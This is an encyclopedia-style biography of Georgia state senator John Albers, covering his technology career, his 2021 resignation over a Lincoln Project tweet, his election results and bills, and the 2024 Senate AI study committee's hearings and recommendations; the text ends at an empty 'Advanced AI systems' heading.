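# John Albers: technology executive, Georgia state senator and chair of the Senate's study of artificial intelligence

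## His career in business and technology

John Albers is a technology executive and a Republican member of the Georgia State Senate. He has represented District 56, based in the suburbs north of Atlanta, since January 2011, and he chairs the Senate's Public Safety Committee. In 2024 he also chaired the Senate's study committee on artificial intelligence (AI).

He could hold an executive's job and a Senate seat at once because Georgia's legislature is part-time. It meets for a few months a year, and its members usually keep other jobs. The 2024 session ran from 8 January to 28 March, according to Ballotpedia's *John Albers*, and most sessions since 2012 have covered roughly the same weeks. The pandemic extended the 2020 session to late June. All 56 senators are up for election every two years. A bill needs 29 votes to pass the Senate, as the television station WSVN reported during a 2021 fight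 over absentee voting. Because that is a majority of all seats, not just of the senators present, an absence has the same effect as a no vote.

Most screening of bills happens in committee. A standing committee is permanent and decides whether bills on its subject go forward. It can also offer a substitute, which replaces a bill's text but keeps its number. A study committee is temporary. It takes testimony between sessions and issues a report, but it cannot pass bills. The lieutenant governor, whom voters elect statewide, presides over the Senate and can also shape its committees. Burt Jones, who held the office in 2024, appointed the members of the AI study committee. Many bills also fail because they run out of time. GPB (2021), the state's public broadcaster, reported that a bill is virtually doomed for the session if it has not passed either chamber by Crossover Day, which fell in early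 March that year.

### Technology management before the Senate

The voter-information site BallotReady has the fullest list of his jobs, in its profile *John Albers*. Such profiles usually draw on what candidates publish about themselves, so much of his business record probably comes from his own account. Zonebourse's *John Albers*, an entry in a French investor database, lists four of the same employers but gives some different dates.

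The BallotReady and Zonebourse profiles of Albers both start with Lucent Technologies, a maker of telephone-network equipment. BallotReady lists him in management there from 1992 to 1998, while Zonebourse lists him as a principal who left in 1997. He gave his age as 37 in the summer of 2010, so he was about 19 or 20 in 1992 and presumably held the management title only in the later years. Lucent did not exist under that name until 1996, when AT&T spun it off, so if the start date is right, he must have begun at AT&T or one of its units.

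His next employer, MarketSource, provides sales services to manufacturers and retailers from Alpharetta, next to Roswell. BallotReady lists him as vice president and chief information officer (CIO), in charge of computer systems and data, from 1999 to 2002. Zonebourse lists him as a director in 1999 only, but the same entry dates MarketSource's founding to 2001, so its dates deserve little weight.

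The two listings agree that Albers was managing partner of Dalco LLC from 2001 to 2007. Dalco was a consulting firm in Franklin, Tennessee, that worked on companies' technology infrastructure, took on outsourced work and recruited staff. Zonebourse dates the firm to 2001, the year he took the post, so he may well have founded it, though neither listing calls him a founder.

By then he had another job at Ronald Blue & Co., a financial services firm in Roswell that planned clients' finances and estates, managed their investments and prepared their tax returns. BallotReady lists him as its CIO, chief marketing officer and principal from 2005 to 2011. Reporter Newspapers, a local news group, partly confirmed this when Albers first ran for the Senate in 2010, printing his occupation as CIO and principal of the firm. Under political experience he had put "Not a politician; business owner and firefighter!"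 It is unclear which business he meant, since by BallotReady's dates he had left Dalco in 2007. He may have meant only that he owned part of Ronald Blue, as principals often do.

### Jobs alongside the Senate seat

Albers changed employers in the year he took office. BallotReady lists him as a partner at Slalom Consulting, a business and technology consultancy, from 2011 to 2016, and as president and chief executive of Saratoga Holdings from 2015. It is the only source for both posts, and it does not describe what Saratoga Holdings does.

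BallotReady omits LifeHope, but Albers named the company in an October 2018 candidate questionnaire for Reporter Newspapers, where he called himself a small business owner and executive. He gave no start date and did not describe the company's business. He may have worked there for part of the time between Slalom and his next listed employer, the law firm Fisher Phillips, which he joined as CIO in 2018. If he was still at LifeHope that October, he joined Fisher Phillips late in the year.

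Albers's post as chief information officer (CIO) of Fisher Phillips is the best documented of his career, because the firm later confirmed his title. Fisher Phillips (2020) described its business as representing employers in labour and employment law. The firm's website describes the CIO's responsibilities in its profile of Michael Steele, who later held the job. The firm runs an information security programme based on ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security risks, to protect its own data and its clients'. The technology department also works with the people who run knowledge management, marketing and finance. Albers had already combined technology with marketing at Ronald Blue.

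His formal education was in management. His official biography, the Georgia State Senate's *Senator John Albers*, lists a Bachelor of Science in organizational leadership from the University of Louisville. It adds that he graduated from the University of Georgia's Legislative Leadership Institute and from "the Cybersecurity program at Harvard University". The biography gives no title or date for the Harvard program, and Harvard has taught cybersecurity in everything from online courses of a few weeks to graduate study. BallotReady lists only the Louisville degree, which suggests the Harvard program was one of the shorter courses. Constellation Research, a technology research firm, calls him an alumnus of all three universities, but his studies at each were probably less alike than that implies. On this evidence, he learned technology mainly by running technology departments.

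BallotReady also lists "City of Alpharetta, Firefighter" among his jobs from 2007 to 2021, though this was volunteer service. Albers told Reporter Newspapers in 2018 that he was a fourth-generation firefighter and a volunteer in Alpharetta, and his Senate biography now describes his firefighting in the past tense. BallotReady lists him as president of the Second Alarm Foundation since 2018.

### The resignation from Fisher Phillips

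Albers had been a senator for seven years when he joined Fisher Phillips. He held both positions for more than two years, until the arrangement ended over a few days in March 2021.

Georgia legislators were then arguing bitterly about voting. Democrats had just carried the state in the presidential election and won both its US Senate seats, after a record 1.3 million people voted by absentee ballot. Republicans responded with a long list of election bills. In mid-March the Lincoln Project, a political action committee founded by Republican opponents of Donald Trump, attacked Albers on Twitter. It identified him as CIO of Fisher Phillips, a firm that prided itself on diversity, and as a co-sponsor of Senate Bill 62 (SB 62), "a bill meant to suppress black votes & institute a new Jim Crow". FOX 5 Atlanta's *Georgia Sen. Albers responds to tweets from political group* quotes the tweet, which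 the group deleted. Fox News reported that the tweets also tagged the firm's clients, including Walmart, Wells Fargo and Starbucks.

Albers co-sponsored the Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 62*, whose text lists him fifth among its sponsors. The bill was mainly about the ballots themselves. It put the precinct's name at the top of each ballot, required a holographic security seal that could not identify the voter, and had officials keep counted absentee ballots in sealed containers, sorted by precinct. The provision closest to individual voters required officials to keep an up-to-date public list of people who had been sent absentee ballots, and let other voters challenge the names on it. Nothing in the bill changed who could vote, when, or by what method. The Senate Ethics Committee's substitute, as published by the General Assembly, replaced the hologram with a wider set of security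 features, including restricted inks and a secure print facility.

LegiScan's *GA SB62* lists only Republican sponsors for the bill, which passed the Senate 37 to 15 on 8 March and then died in a House committee. The roll call in FastDemocracy's *Elections and Primaries; name and designation of the precinct* shows that Albers voted yes, as did the Democrats Gail Davenport, Sally Harrell, Harold Jones II and Nan Orrock. It would be odd for these Democrats to back a bill meant to suppress Black votes.

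Fair Fight, the voting-rights group that the Democrat Stacey Abrams launched, had already called a different bill, Senate Bill 241 (SB 241), "Jim Crow 2.0", after the laws that once enforced segregation in the South. SB 241 would have ended Georgia's practice of letting any voter request an absentee ballot without giving a reason. WSVN reported that it would have kept the option only for people aged 65 and over, people with physical disabilities and people out of town on election day. It passed the Senate on the same day as SB 62, by 29 votes, the minimum required, to 20.

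Albers was not one of the 29. GPB reported that he was one of only three Republican senators who did not co-sponsor SB 241, and one of four who avoided the vote. Fox News later wrongly reported that he had voted against it, when the Senate had excused him. His reasons are not on record. Kay Kirkpatrick, another of the four, said she opposed the absentee provision but wanted the bill to move forward so it could become a compromise. Albers did not answer the same question, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The case of the missing Republican senators on a GOP voting bill* (2021). He may have been worried about re-election. WSVN counted him among the Republicans who could face tough re-election fights in a changing metropolitan area, and he had won in 2020 with 51.1% of the vote.

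Fair Fight complained that Albers and three other senators sat out the vote on SB 241 when they could have joined together to stop it. The bill had 29 votes, so it would still have passed, 29 to 24, if all four had voted no. By not voting, they gave up the chance to put their opposition on record.

Albers had also supported other voting bills from his party. In February he voted for a bill to require identification with absentee ballot applications, according to FastDemocracy's *Elections and Primaries; submission of identification in connection with absentee ballot applications*. He was also a sponsor of a bill on what poll watchers could observe at counting centres, listed in LegiScan's *GA SB74*. Someone who thought such measures harmful could have cited those bills against him, but the Lincoln Project based its charge on a ballot-security bill. It may have confused SB 62 with SB 241.

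Albers later said that he lost his job within 24 hours of the tweets. Over the weekend of 20 and 21 March 2021, Fisher Phillips told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he had resigned (*Georgia GOP lawmaker loses job after Lincoln Project’s ‘clearly false’ tweet*). Ballotpedia, citing a Law.com report of 25 March, gives a fuller version of the firm's statement. The firm had concluded that his role as a legislator was "incompatible with his role as our chief information officer", and it thanked him for his accomplishments as "an excellent professional". The statement did not explain why the roles were incompatible. He had held both since 2018, but the tweets naming the firm's clients were new that March.

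It seems most likely that Albers resigned from Fisher Phillips because the firm wanted him to. He told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he had resigned because he cared too much about the firm and its people to cause an issue, but in a statement the same Monday he said that he had "lost" his job. Law360's *Ga. Pol Leaves Fisher Phillips Over Support For Election Bills* reported that he was forced to resign. According to Fox News, Albers told National Review that a non-disclosure agreement kept him from describing the conversation and that he wished he were still working there.

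He replied that the accusation was "clearly false". On Monday 22 March he addressed the Senate, at times in tears, and released a statement, which the Georgia State Senate published as *Sen. John Albers Releases Statement on the Lincoln Project* (2021). He defended the security features in SB 62 as best practice and said that he had neither sponsored nor voted for the bills to limit no-excuse absentee voting and reduce weekend voting. That is accurate for SB 241, but it omits that he had not voted against the bill either. He argued that the Lincoln Project had set out to destroy his career by tagging his employer and its clients. He told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that he was a victim of "cancel culture and economic terrorism". Nate Nesbitt, the group's director of strategic partnerships, applied the phrase instead to making voting harder for the taxpayers who pay legislators' salaries.

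Three days later the legislature passed the resulting election law, Senate Bill 202 (SB 202), and Governor Brian Kemp signed it the same day. LegiScan's *GA SB202* gives the final Senate vote as 34 to 20, and NWPB's *Georgia Governor Signs Election Overhaul, Including Changes To Absentee Voting* describes it as a party-line vote. Republicans held 34 seats, according to LegiScan's *Roll Call* from earlier that month, so Albers almost certainly voted yes. By then legislators had dropped the plans to require an excuse for absentee voting and to cut weekend hours. The law added a Saturday of early voting and required special security paper for ballots, an idea close to SB 62. It also imposed new identification rules for absentee voters, restricted drop boxes and made it a crime to hand food or drink to people waiting in line to vote.

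That May, he told the conservative outlet The Daily Signal that SB 202 was "a great bill" and that he was very proud of the work (del Guidice, 2021, *What Media Got Wrong on Georgia's New Election Law*). These comments, made after he lost the job, gave critics of the law firmer grounds for objecting to his record than the Lincoln Project had offered before he lost it.

Other Georgia legislators run the same risk, and the pressure does not have to come from a national campaign group. State Representative Vance Smith, also a Republican, lost his job as president of the Harris County Chamber of Commerce soon after he voted against a bill that Kemp wanted. *GOP lawmaker loses job hours after he opposed Brian Kemp’s priority bill*, in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, suggested that the two events were connected but did not say so outright.

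Albers does not appear to have taken another job with a large employer. BallotReady lists him as managing partner of Sentry IT from 2021 and still head of Saratoga Holdings, while Zonebourse shows no current post. If BallotReady is right, he has since worked at companies he runs, where no employer can ask him to choose between the job and the Senate.

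## Elections, committee chairmanships and lawmaking since 2011

Albers first won his Senate seat by 201 votes. Dan Moody, who had represented north Fulton County for eight years, was retiring in 2010. That May, he endorsed Albers at a local Republican breakfast. The campaign's press release, *Senator Dan Moody Endorses John Albers to Replace Him* (2010), called Albers the leading candidate.

He came second in the July primary. Ballotpedia gives Brandon Beach 5,280 votes (38.0%), Albers 4,655 (33.5%) and David Belle Isle 3,959 (28.5%). Nobody had a majority, so Beach and Albers went to a runoff on 10 August, which Albers won by 7,156 votes to 6,955. Turnout was slightly higher than in the primary. Albers added about 2,500 votes to his July total and Beach about 1,700, so Belle Isle's supporters probably leaned towards Albers. No Democrat filed, so Albers was unopposed in November. Beach later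 joined him in the Senate from District 21 and left in 2025 to become treasurer of the United States.

As senator-elect, Albers set out his first aims in a column, *Leading the Way to a Brighter Future for Georgia* (Albers, 2010). The most specific concerned the toll on Georgia 400, the highway that carries north Fulton's commuters into Atlanta. The state's tollway authority had just extended the toll for ten years, and Albers wanted local voters to decide instead whether it should continue. The state stopped collecting it in 2013.

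### Results since 2012

No Republican opposed Albers in a primary from 2012 to 2024. His November results varied much more.

| Year | Democratic opponent | Albers's share | Albers's lead in votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Akhtar Sadiq | 67.3% | 24,707 |
| 2014 | Akhtar Sadiq | 69.7% | 19,647 |
| 2016 | Patrick Thompson | 59.9% | 16,233 |
| 2018 | Ellyn Jeager | 52.5% | 3,972 |
| 2020 | Sarah Beeson | 51.1% | 2,192 |
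| 2022 | Patrick Thompson | 61.6% | 21,965 |
| 2024 | JD Jordan | 61.2% | 26,556 |
| 2026 | Patrick Thompson | 54.0% | 7,706 |

Albers came close to losing his seat in 2020 but won by more than 20 points in 2022. After the 2024 election, he wrote on his website that he had carried every precinct in a "landslide victory".

The recovery coincided with a new map of Senate districts, which the Republican-controlled legislature drew in 2021 after the census. District 56 was entirely in Fulton County when Albers first won it, and it now also includes parts of Cobb and Cherokee counties.

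Comparing the 2020 and 2024 elections gives a rough estimate of how much the new district boundaries helped Albers. His share of the vote rose by 10 points, while Donald Trump's share in Georgia rose by only about 1.5. That leaves about 8.5 points to be explained by the new boundaries and by any gain in Albers's strength or decline in his opponent's. In 2024 he ran about 5 points ahead of Trump in the new district. If he had no such advantage in 2020, the boundaries added only about 3.5 points, but if he had the same advantage then, they added nearly all of the 8.5. The higher figure seems more plausible because many suburban Republicans ran ahead of Trump in 2020, and Albers had already been in office for ten years. In that case, a less familiar Republican would probably have lost the old district.

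In November 2026 Albers faced Thompson for the third time and won by 52,410 votes to 44,704. His share of the vote fell by about 7 points from 2024, in a year when Democrats won every statewide office and took the state House. The new boundaries do not fully explain his win. Trump carried District 56 by 12.4 points in 2024, but he carried District 45, in Gwinnett and Barrow counties, by 14.2 points, and its Republican senator lost in 2026.

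Republicans lost four Senate seats and kept a majority of 29 to 27. If Albers had also lost, the chamber would have been tied. A bill needs 29 votes to pass, as Bluestein (2026) noted in *Georgia’s Senate GOP leader leaves room for Medicaid talks after rout*. Republicans can therefore still pass a bill alone, but only if all of them vote for it. "If somebody gets the flu it could change everything", the former majority leader Ronnie Chance told Bunch (2026), in *Incoming Georgia lieutenant governor Josh McLaurin faces Senate power struggle*. In 2021, by contrast, the majority was large enough that Albers could sit out the absentee-ballot vote without defeating the bill.

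### Committee posts

Ballotpedia lists Albers as vice chairman of both the Public Safety Committee and the Science and Technology Committee in his first term, 2011-2012. Science and Technology was closer to his work as a technology executive, but he had left that committee by the 2013 session. He remained vice chairman of Public Safety until he became its chairman in 2019.

Albers has been chairman of Public Safety and vice chairman of Finance, the tax committee, since 2019. Before that he chaired State Institutions and Property, in 2013-2014, and then State and Local Governmental Operations, which handles bills about cities and counties. Ballotpedia lists him as chairman of the latter at the start of both the 2015 and 2017 sessions.

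He also sits on Appropriations, which handles the state budget. He had joined it by 2015. His official Senate biography also lists Rules and Urban Affairs, along with ex officio seats on Government Oversight and on Regulated Industries and Utilities. Ballotpedia's list for 2025-2026 leaves out Rules, which helps decide which bills reach the Senate floor.

As chairman of Public Safety, Albers has most influence before a bill gets that far. He sets the committee's agenda, so he can hold up a bill by not scheduling it. He can also start work on a subject before there is a bill. In September 2025 he told constituents that he had appointed a subcommittee on Next Generation 911, the replacement of telephone-era emergency call systems with internet-based ones that can also carry texts, images and more precise locations. Its members were to meet while the legislature was out of session. Any bill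 they recommended would still need a vote in the full committee and then in both chambers. Albers could appoint the subcommittee himself, whereas he had needed the lieutenant governor to appoint the members of the AI study committee in 2024.

Albers depends on others for the chairmanship itself. The lieutenant governor normally assigns senators to committees, and so has much control over which bills reach the floor. But that power comes from the Senate's own rules, as Bunch (2026) explained in *Georgia has a powerful lieutenant governor. Will it stay that way?*, and the majority can change them. Republican senators took the power from Mark Taylor, a Democrat, in 2003, and from Casey Cagle, a fellow Republican, in 2011 after a dispute over a hospital tax. The 2011 change came within two hours of the session's opening, on Albers's first day as a senator, so he probably owed his first committee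 posts to the Senate's Republican leaders and not to Cagle. The power later returned to the lieutenant governor, and Burt Jones used it without restrictions.

Jones leaves office in January 2027. His successor will be Josh McLaurin, a Democratic senator who defeated the Republican Greg Dolezal (Mecke, 2026, *Democrat Josh McLaurin defeats Greg Dolezal in Georgia lieutenant governor race*). By late November, Republican senators were preparing to limit McLaurin's authority, according to Bluestein. In early December, *Consensus or conflict?* (Bluestein, 2026) described McLaurin as still trying to work out how much power he would have, and the Senate had not announced its 2027 committee assignments.

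If Republicans take over the committee assignments, they have little obvious reason to remove Albers from Public Safety. If McLaurin keeps control of them, a Democrat will decide whether Albers stays. In either case, the chairmanship will carry less power than it did, because Democrats will hold the House by 92 to 88 and the governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, is a Democrat. As chair, Albers could still block bills in his committee, but he would need Democratic votes to turn any into law.

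### Bills on organ transport, protests and libraries

In 2025 Albers wrote Senate Bill 58 (SB 58), the Georgia Transporting Life-Saving Organs and Personnel Act, which set up a licensing system for emergency vehicles that carry donated organs and the medical staff who work with them. Donated organs stay usable for only hours, and the act allows these vehicles to operate on the road much as ambulances do. The House passed it without opposition, along with his second organ donation bill, Senate Bill 84, and Governor Brian Kemp signed SB 58 on 9 May 2025, according to Albers. His Senate biography also credits him with an earlier organ donation law, the Giving the Gift of Life Act.

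Albers co-sponsored the far more contentious Senate Bill 171 in February 2021, the month before he lost his job at Fisher Phillips. It would have raised the penalties for certain offences committed during an "unlawful assembly". The American Civil Liberties Union of Georgia said that the bill "tramples on and makes a mockery of the First Amendment", which protects speech and peaceful assembly. The objection has some merit, because the same act would have carried a heavier punishment at a protest than elsewhere. The bill had not received a committee vote by that year's Crossover Day, even though one of its sponsors chaired a standing committee.

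In January 2024 he co-sponsored Senate Bill 390, which would have withheld government money from libraries affiliated with the American Library Association. Supporters of the bill accused the association of promoting an ideology and of influencing how librarians obtain their certificates. The bill did not become law.

### Party labels in metro Atlanta

The most consequential election law closely connected to Albers is House Bill 369, which Kemp signed in May 2026. It removes party labels from most county elections in Clayton, Cobb, DeKalb, Fulton and Gwinnett, the five most populous counties in metro Atlanta. The change applies to district attorneys, solicitors general (who prosecute lesser offences), county commissioners and tax commissioners. Sheriffs and the DeKalb County Commission are exempt.

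Albers had worked on the idea for years. The themes on his 2014 campaign website included "Milton County", a reference to the proposal to make north Fulton a separate county again, as much of it had been until the early 1930s. In 2022 he was first sponsor of a bill to make Fulton County Commission elections nonpartisan, and his old opponent Beach co-sponsored it. LegiScan's *GA SB437* (2022) includes an enrolled text, which means both chambers passed the bill. It evidently never took effect, since Fulton still had partisan commission elections in 2026.

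*Senate Bill 573* (Setzler, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2026) proposed nonpartisan elections for district attorneys and county officers in certain counties, with Albers third among its five sponsors. However, the text that became law that year was a substitute for a House bill on food trucks. That bill had already met the Crossover Day deadline (East Cobb News, *Cobb Democrats speak out against non-partisan elections law*), so the new text could move forward late in the session. The Washington Examiner's *Brian Kemp passes election change to make Atlanta races more competitive for Republicans* (2026) calls Albers the "initial sponsor", which probably means that he put forward the new text in the Senate, since a senator cannot be the original sponsor of a House bill.

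All 32 Republicans present voted for the bill on 25 March, and 21 Democrats voted against it, according to Ballotpedia's *Georgia lawmakers make some county races nonpartisan, enact five other election bills*. The House passed it two days later by 93 to 64.

Albers defended the bill as a public safety measure. He told a local outlet that it "has nothing to do with a party" and pointed to the large events coming to Atlanta, including the Super Bowl. "If you want to keep Georgians safe, you'll be for it", he said. AJC's *Georgia Republicans move to redraw political map of metro Atlanta* (2026) reported that other Republicans argued more broadly that local offices should be less political.

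The safety argument doesn't fit the law well. Prosecutors affect public safety, and voters who ignore party might judge them more on their record. But the law leaves out sheriffs, the county officials most directly involved in law enforcement, and includes tax commissioners, who have nothing to do with it. The timing doesn't fit either, because the law takes effect on 1 January 2028 and Atlanta hosts the Super Bowl that February, before anyone elected under the law will be in office.

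Democrats saw the bill as an attempt by Republicans to win back offices they could no longer win under their party's name. Cobb, for example, was a Republican stronghold from the 1980s until 2018 and now has a Democratic majority on its commission. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that the change would also apply to Fani Willis, the Fulton district attorney who prosecuted Trump and whom Republicans had repeatedly targeted.

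Opponents also argued that if nonpartisan elections are best practice, all 159 Georgia counties should have them, not just the five the bill covers, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Metro Atlanta leaders urge veto of controversial election bill*. One speaker called the bill "plain out discrimination" against some of the state's most diverse counties, according to NTD's *Georgia House Passes Bill Requiring Nonpartisan Elections in Metro Atlanta*. This objection is harder to answer, and it applies within Albers's own district, where his constituents in Fulton and Cobb will lose the party labels while those in Cherokee, a heavily Republican county, will keep them. AJC's *Metro Atlanta leaders urge Kemp to veto bill to make some offices nonpartisan* (2026) reported that a group of district attorneys was preparing a lawsuit before Kemp had signed the bill.

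The law also moves these elections from November to the date of the statewide primary, when far fewer people vote. In District 56, about 20,500 people voted in the two parties' uncontested Senate primaries in May 2024, compared with 118,228 in the Senate race that November. Republicans cast 61% of those primary votes, the same share that Albers won in November, so a smaller electorate is not always more Republican.

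Three of the five sponsors of Senate Bill 573 (Ed Setzler, Shawn Still and Clint Dixon) lost their seats in November 2026, leaving only Albers and Kay Kirkpatrick. The incoming Democratic House and governor may try to repeal the law before it takes effect. To get a repeal through the Senate, they would need every Democrat and two Republicans.

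## How he came to lead the Senate's study of artificial intelligence

Albers took up AI in the Senate as chairman of the Public Safety Committee. On 21 August 2023, he and Chuck Payne, the Republican who then chaired the Science and Technology Committee, announced that their committees would hold a joint hearing on AI on 1 November. Albers had not sat on Payne's committee since his first term, so without a joint hearing he might have had to leave the subject to others. In the announcement, he said that AI may be "one of the greatest disruptors in history" and carries "monumental risk" (Georgia Senate, 2023).

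### The hearing of November 2023

ChatGPT had been public for eleven months when the committees met, and President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI that week. The senators spent part of the hearing on machines that might one day be smarter than people. Peter Stockburger, a partner at the law firm Dentons, told them that traditional lawmaking would eventually "hit a ceiling" as the technology advanced, and he thought it suited AI poorly because machines do not respond to punishment. He wanted states to write rules that machines could read, and to admit AI systems only to networks that met the state's standards. Georgia Recorder (2023) reported his suggestion that Georgia could allow only very simple AI while California took a different approach. It is hard to see how one state could enforce such a limit, since its residents use AI systems that run on servers elsewhere.

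Maria Saab of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, gave nearly the opposite advice, according to The Center Square's *Georgia lawmakers weigh whether AI legislation needed*. She suggested that legislators first ask whether AI adds a new risk, and then consider amending existing laws instead of writing new ones. Amazon sells AI services and has reason to prefer few new rules, but the question is still a good one because AI can be used to commit existing crimes, such as fraud with a cloned voice.

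Russ Goodman, a Republican, worried about blackmail with faked images and about terrorist attacks. "We're dealing with something we can't outfigure", he said. Mike Dugan, also a Republican, asked whether there should be safety nets "on the front side". Harold Jones II, a Democrat, asked whether a worker would be paid when an employer used the worker's records to train an AI system. Albers asked about AI tutors and budgeting, and advised his colleagues to agree on a safe word with their families in case a scammer imitated a relative's voice.

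Albers compared AI to the invention of the wheel. He told the hearing that he wanted Georgia to have a governance framework for AI within six months, the state news service Capitol Beat reported. He and Payne called a second joint hearing for 4 December, this time with the House's technology committee. That month Albers also spoke at a state government summit on AI. Digital Services Georgia's account of the summit, *A Glimpse Into the State’s Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), mentions that the Georgia Technology Authority, which runs the state's computer systems, had already published an AI policy and guidelines for state agencies. These gave the executive branch the beginnings of a framework while the Senate still had no committee to design one.

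### Senate Resolution 476

Albers was the first-named sponsor of the resolution that created the study committee. The introduced text of the Georgia Senate's *Senate Resolution 476* (2024), filed on 24 January, lists Randy Robertson, Jason Anavitarte, Goodman and Brandon Beach after him. LegiScan's *GA SR476* (2024) lists twelve sponsors, eleven of them Republicans. The Senate adopted the resolution on 26 March by 52 votes to 1, but that single vote covered a consent calendar of study committees, so it is weak evidence of enthusiasm for studying AI.

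The Science and Technology Committee's substitute, the Georgia Senate's *Creating the Senate Study Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, provided for nine members, all appointed by the lieutenant governor. Two of the six Senate seats were reserved for the chairmen of Public Safety and of Science and Technology, so Albers had a guaranteed place on the committee he had proposed. Lieutenant Governor Burt Jones still had to choose the chairman. Albers was the obvious choice because he had sponsored the resolution, helped to run the hearings and spent his career in technology. Jones had also praised him and Payne for "proactive work" on AI in August 2023. On 24 May 2024, three weeks after Albers's six-month deadline had passed, the Office of Lt. Governor Burt Jones (2024) announced that Albers would lead the committee.

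### Members and meetings

The committee had four Republican senators (Albers, Max Burns, Ed Setzler and Shawn Still) and two Democrats (Jason Esteves and Sheikh Rahman). Payne was not on it. Setzler, who had taken over the Science and Technology Committee by December 2024, presumably filled the seat reserved for its chairman.

The resolution also required an academic, an attorney and a business professional, each with expert knowledge of AI. According to the Georgia Senate's list of 2024 committees, Jones chose Pascal Van Hentenryck, who directs an AI centre at Georgia Tech; Robyn Crittenden of the consultancy Deloitte; and Fred Miskawi of the technology consultancy CGI. Crittenden, a lawyer who had briefly been Georgia's secretary of state, probably took the attorney's seat. Miskawi had testified at the 2023 hearing.

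They met eight times. The details below come from Georgia Senate's *Final Report of the Senate Study Committee on Artificial Intelligence (SR 476)* (2024).

| Date in 2024 | Place | Subjects | Where the speakers came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | State Capitol, Atlanta | Existing AI laws | Senate staff |
| 17 July | Georgia Tech, Atlanta | Universities, effects on society | Georgia Tech, University of Georgia, Georgia College & State University |
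| 14 August | Trilith Studios, Fayetteville | Entertainment, transport | Trilith, Filmbook Media, state transport department, Smart Cities |
| 12 September | Georgia Cyber Center, Augusta | Cybersecurity, privacy | TechNet, Booz Allen Hamilton, US Army, Heritage Foundation |
| 2 October | Online | Schools, AI rules abroad | Khan Academy, Future of Privacy Forum, state education department, CGI |
| 23 October | University of Georgia farm, Watkinsville | Farming, workforce | State agriculture commissioner, University of Georgia, manufacturers' association, IBM |
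| 8 November | State Capitol | Healthcare, public safety | Emory Healthcare, Augusta University, Amazon Web Services, Mission Critical Partners, Deloitte |
| 3 December | State Capitol | Final report | None |

The main disagreement emerged at the first meeting. Hayley Williams, who directs the Senate's policy research office, described the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI and leaves low-risk ones alone. Burns said he hoped Georgia would support innovation and avoid the European emphasis on restrictions. Esteves replied that protecting citizens should be "the priority for us", according to WABE's *Artificial Intelligence on the minds of Georgia Senate study committee*. Senate staff recommended starting with data privacy. Now Habersham's *Georgia Senate committee to take on possible AI legislation* reported that about 18 states already had comprehensive privacy laws, while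 only Colorado had tried to regulate AI itself.

Some of the later testimony led fairly directly to recommendations. When Albers asked why more family farms did not adopt new technology, the agriculture commissioner, Tyler Harper, said the reason was usually cost and suggested financial incentives. The committee later recommended grants for small farms. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued for a privacy law that would let people see, correct and delete the data companies hold on them, and the committee also recommended a privacy law.

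About 30 people spoke, and most of them used AI, taught it or sold it. No union, civil liberties group or organisation working mainly on the dangers of advanced AI testified. The outside members added little to the range of views, because Van Hentenryck and Miskawi testified themselves and Crittenden's firm sent a witness. The committee's first recommendation was that every public body in Georgia should write an AI plan. Deloitte and CGI both sell that kind of advice. This does not make the recommendation wrong, and senators held six of the nine seats, but a consumer advocate in one of the other three would have been a useful check.

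### What the committee recommended as law

The committee adopted its report unanimously on 3 December 2024, with eight of its nine members attending in person or by video and Van Hentenryck absent. The report runs to 185 pages, but the 22 recommendations take up only four, and most of the rest is material from the witnesses. According to GPB, Albers said the recommendations did not call for specific bills yet, "but you can certainly see that coming". He expected some to become legislation and others orders from the governor. The committee did not sort them that way, but around half would need a new law or public money.

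The committee wanted a comprehensive data privacy law "similar to other states". It gave no details, although those states' laws differ on important points, such as whether consumers can sue.

The committee made two proposals on deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made imitations of real people. It first called for an updated law that would cover election interference and require labels. It then called for severe criminal penalties for deepfakes that confuse people or spread disinformation. It also said that using deepfakes to advertise or influence "has no legitimate purpose" and should be banned, with developers held accountable. The two proposals do not fit together well, because a label is of little use on a deepfake that is illegal anyway. The ban would also cover an advertisement with an actor's authorised digital double, although the committee wanted to attract more AI-assisted film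 production to Georgia. WABE had reported free speech objections to earlier proposals on deepfakes, and a ban this broad would invite more.

Several recommendations dealt with disclosure. Companies would have to reveal how they use AI in products and services, especially where it affects people's freedom, finances or health. Any interaction between a person and an AI interface would have to include "a full disclosure". The reach of these rules would depend on the committee's broad proposed legal definition of AI. It covers any machine-based system that takes in text, images, sound or other information and uses it to imitate a human mental process such as learning, planning or predicting, which would arguably include an email spam filter.

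The committee's proposal on liability would affect AI companies the most. It said that any AI product should meet the same legal standards as a physical one, and that people harmed by it should have the same protections. The maker of a defective physical product can owe damages even if nobody proves carelessness, but courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. The change would give developers a strong financial reason to test their systems. It would also raise hard questions about who counts as the maker when one company trains a model and another builds an application on it.

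The committee also proposed a state board for AI, voluntary certification for companies committed to transparency, more incentives for entertainment projects that use AI, and help for small farms through grants or private aid.

Setzler described the committee's approach as the opposite of regulatory. "Sometimes, government does best when it does least," he said at the final meeting. Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) describes the recommendations as targeted interventions rather than sweeping regulation. This is true of most of them, but the liability rules would apply to any AI product and the disclosure rules to any AI conversation. The unanimous vote may have been easier to get because members did not have to agree on the wording of a bill.

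### What it asked of agencies, schools and local governments

The longest recommendation was that every state agency, city, county and school system "must develop a comprehensive AI plan and policy". The committee listed ten things to consider, including ethics, data security, staff training, ways for people to override an AI system's decisions, and a procedure for reporting malfunctions. GPB counted 538 cities, 159 counties and 181 school systems, so the recommendation would cover 878 local bodies plus the state agencies. Many of the cities are tiny, and an AI ethics board, which is also on the list, makes little sense for a town with a handful of employees.

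The committee also wanted public bodies to report which AI tools they use and what return they get on their spending. It advised the state to recommend particular tools to its agencies and to consider where the data behind them comes from.

The committee recommended preparing students for AI rather than banning it. It asked for AI plans for schools, universities and technical colleges, as well as AI courses developed with private partners and retraining for workers. It encouraged police and emergency services to find appropriate uses for AI. It also encouraged health agencies to make AI tools available in poorer communities and to study AI's effects on mental health. It favoured having a person take part in or supervise decisions in sensitive fields such as medicine, public safety and finance. The last of its 22 recommendations was that government, business and universities work together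 on research and training.

### Advanced AI systems

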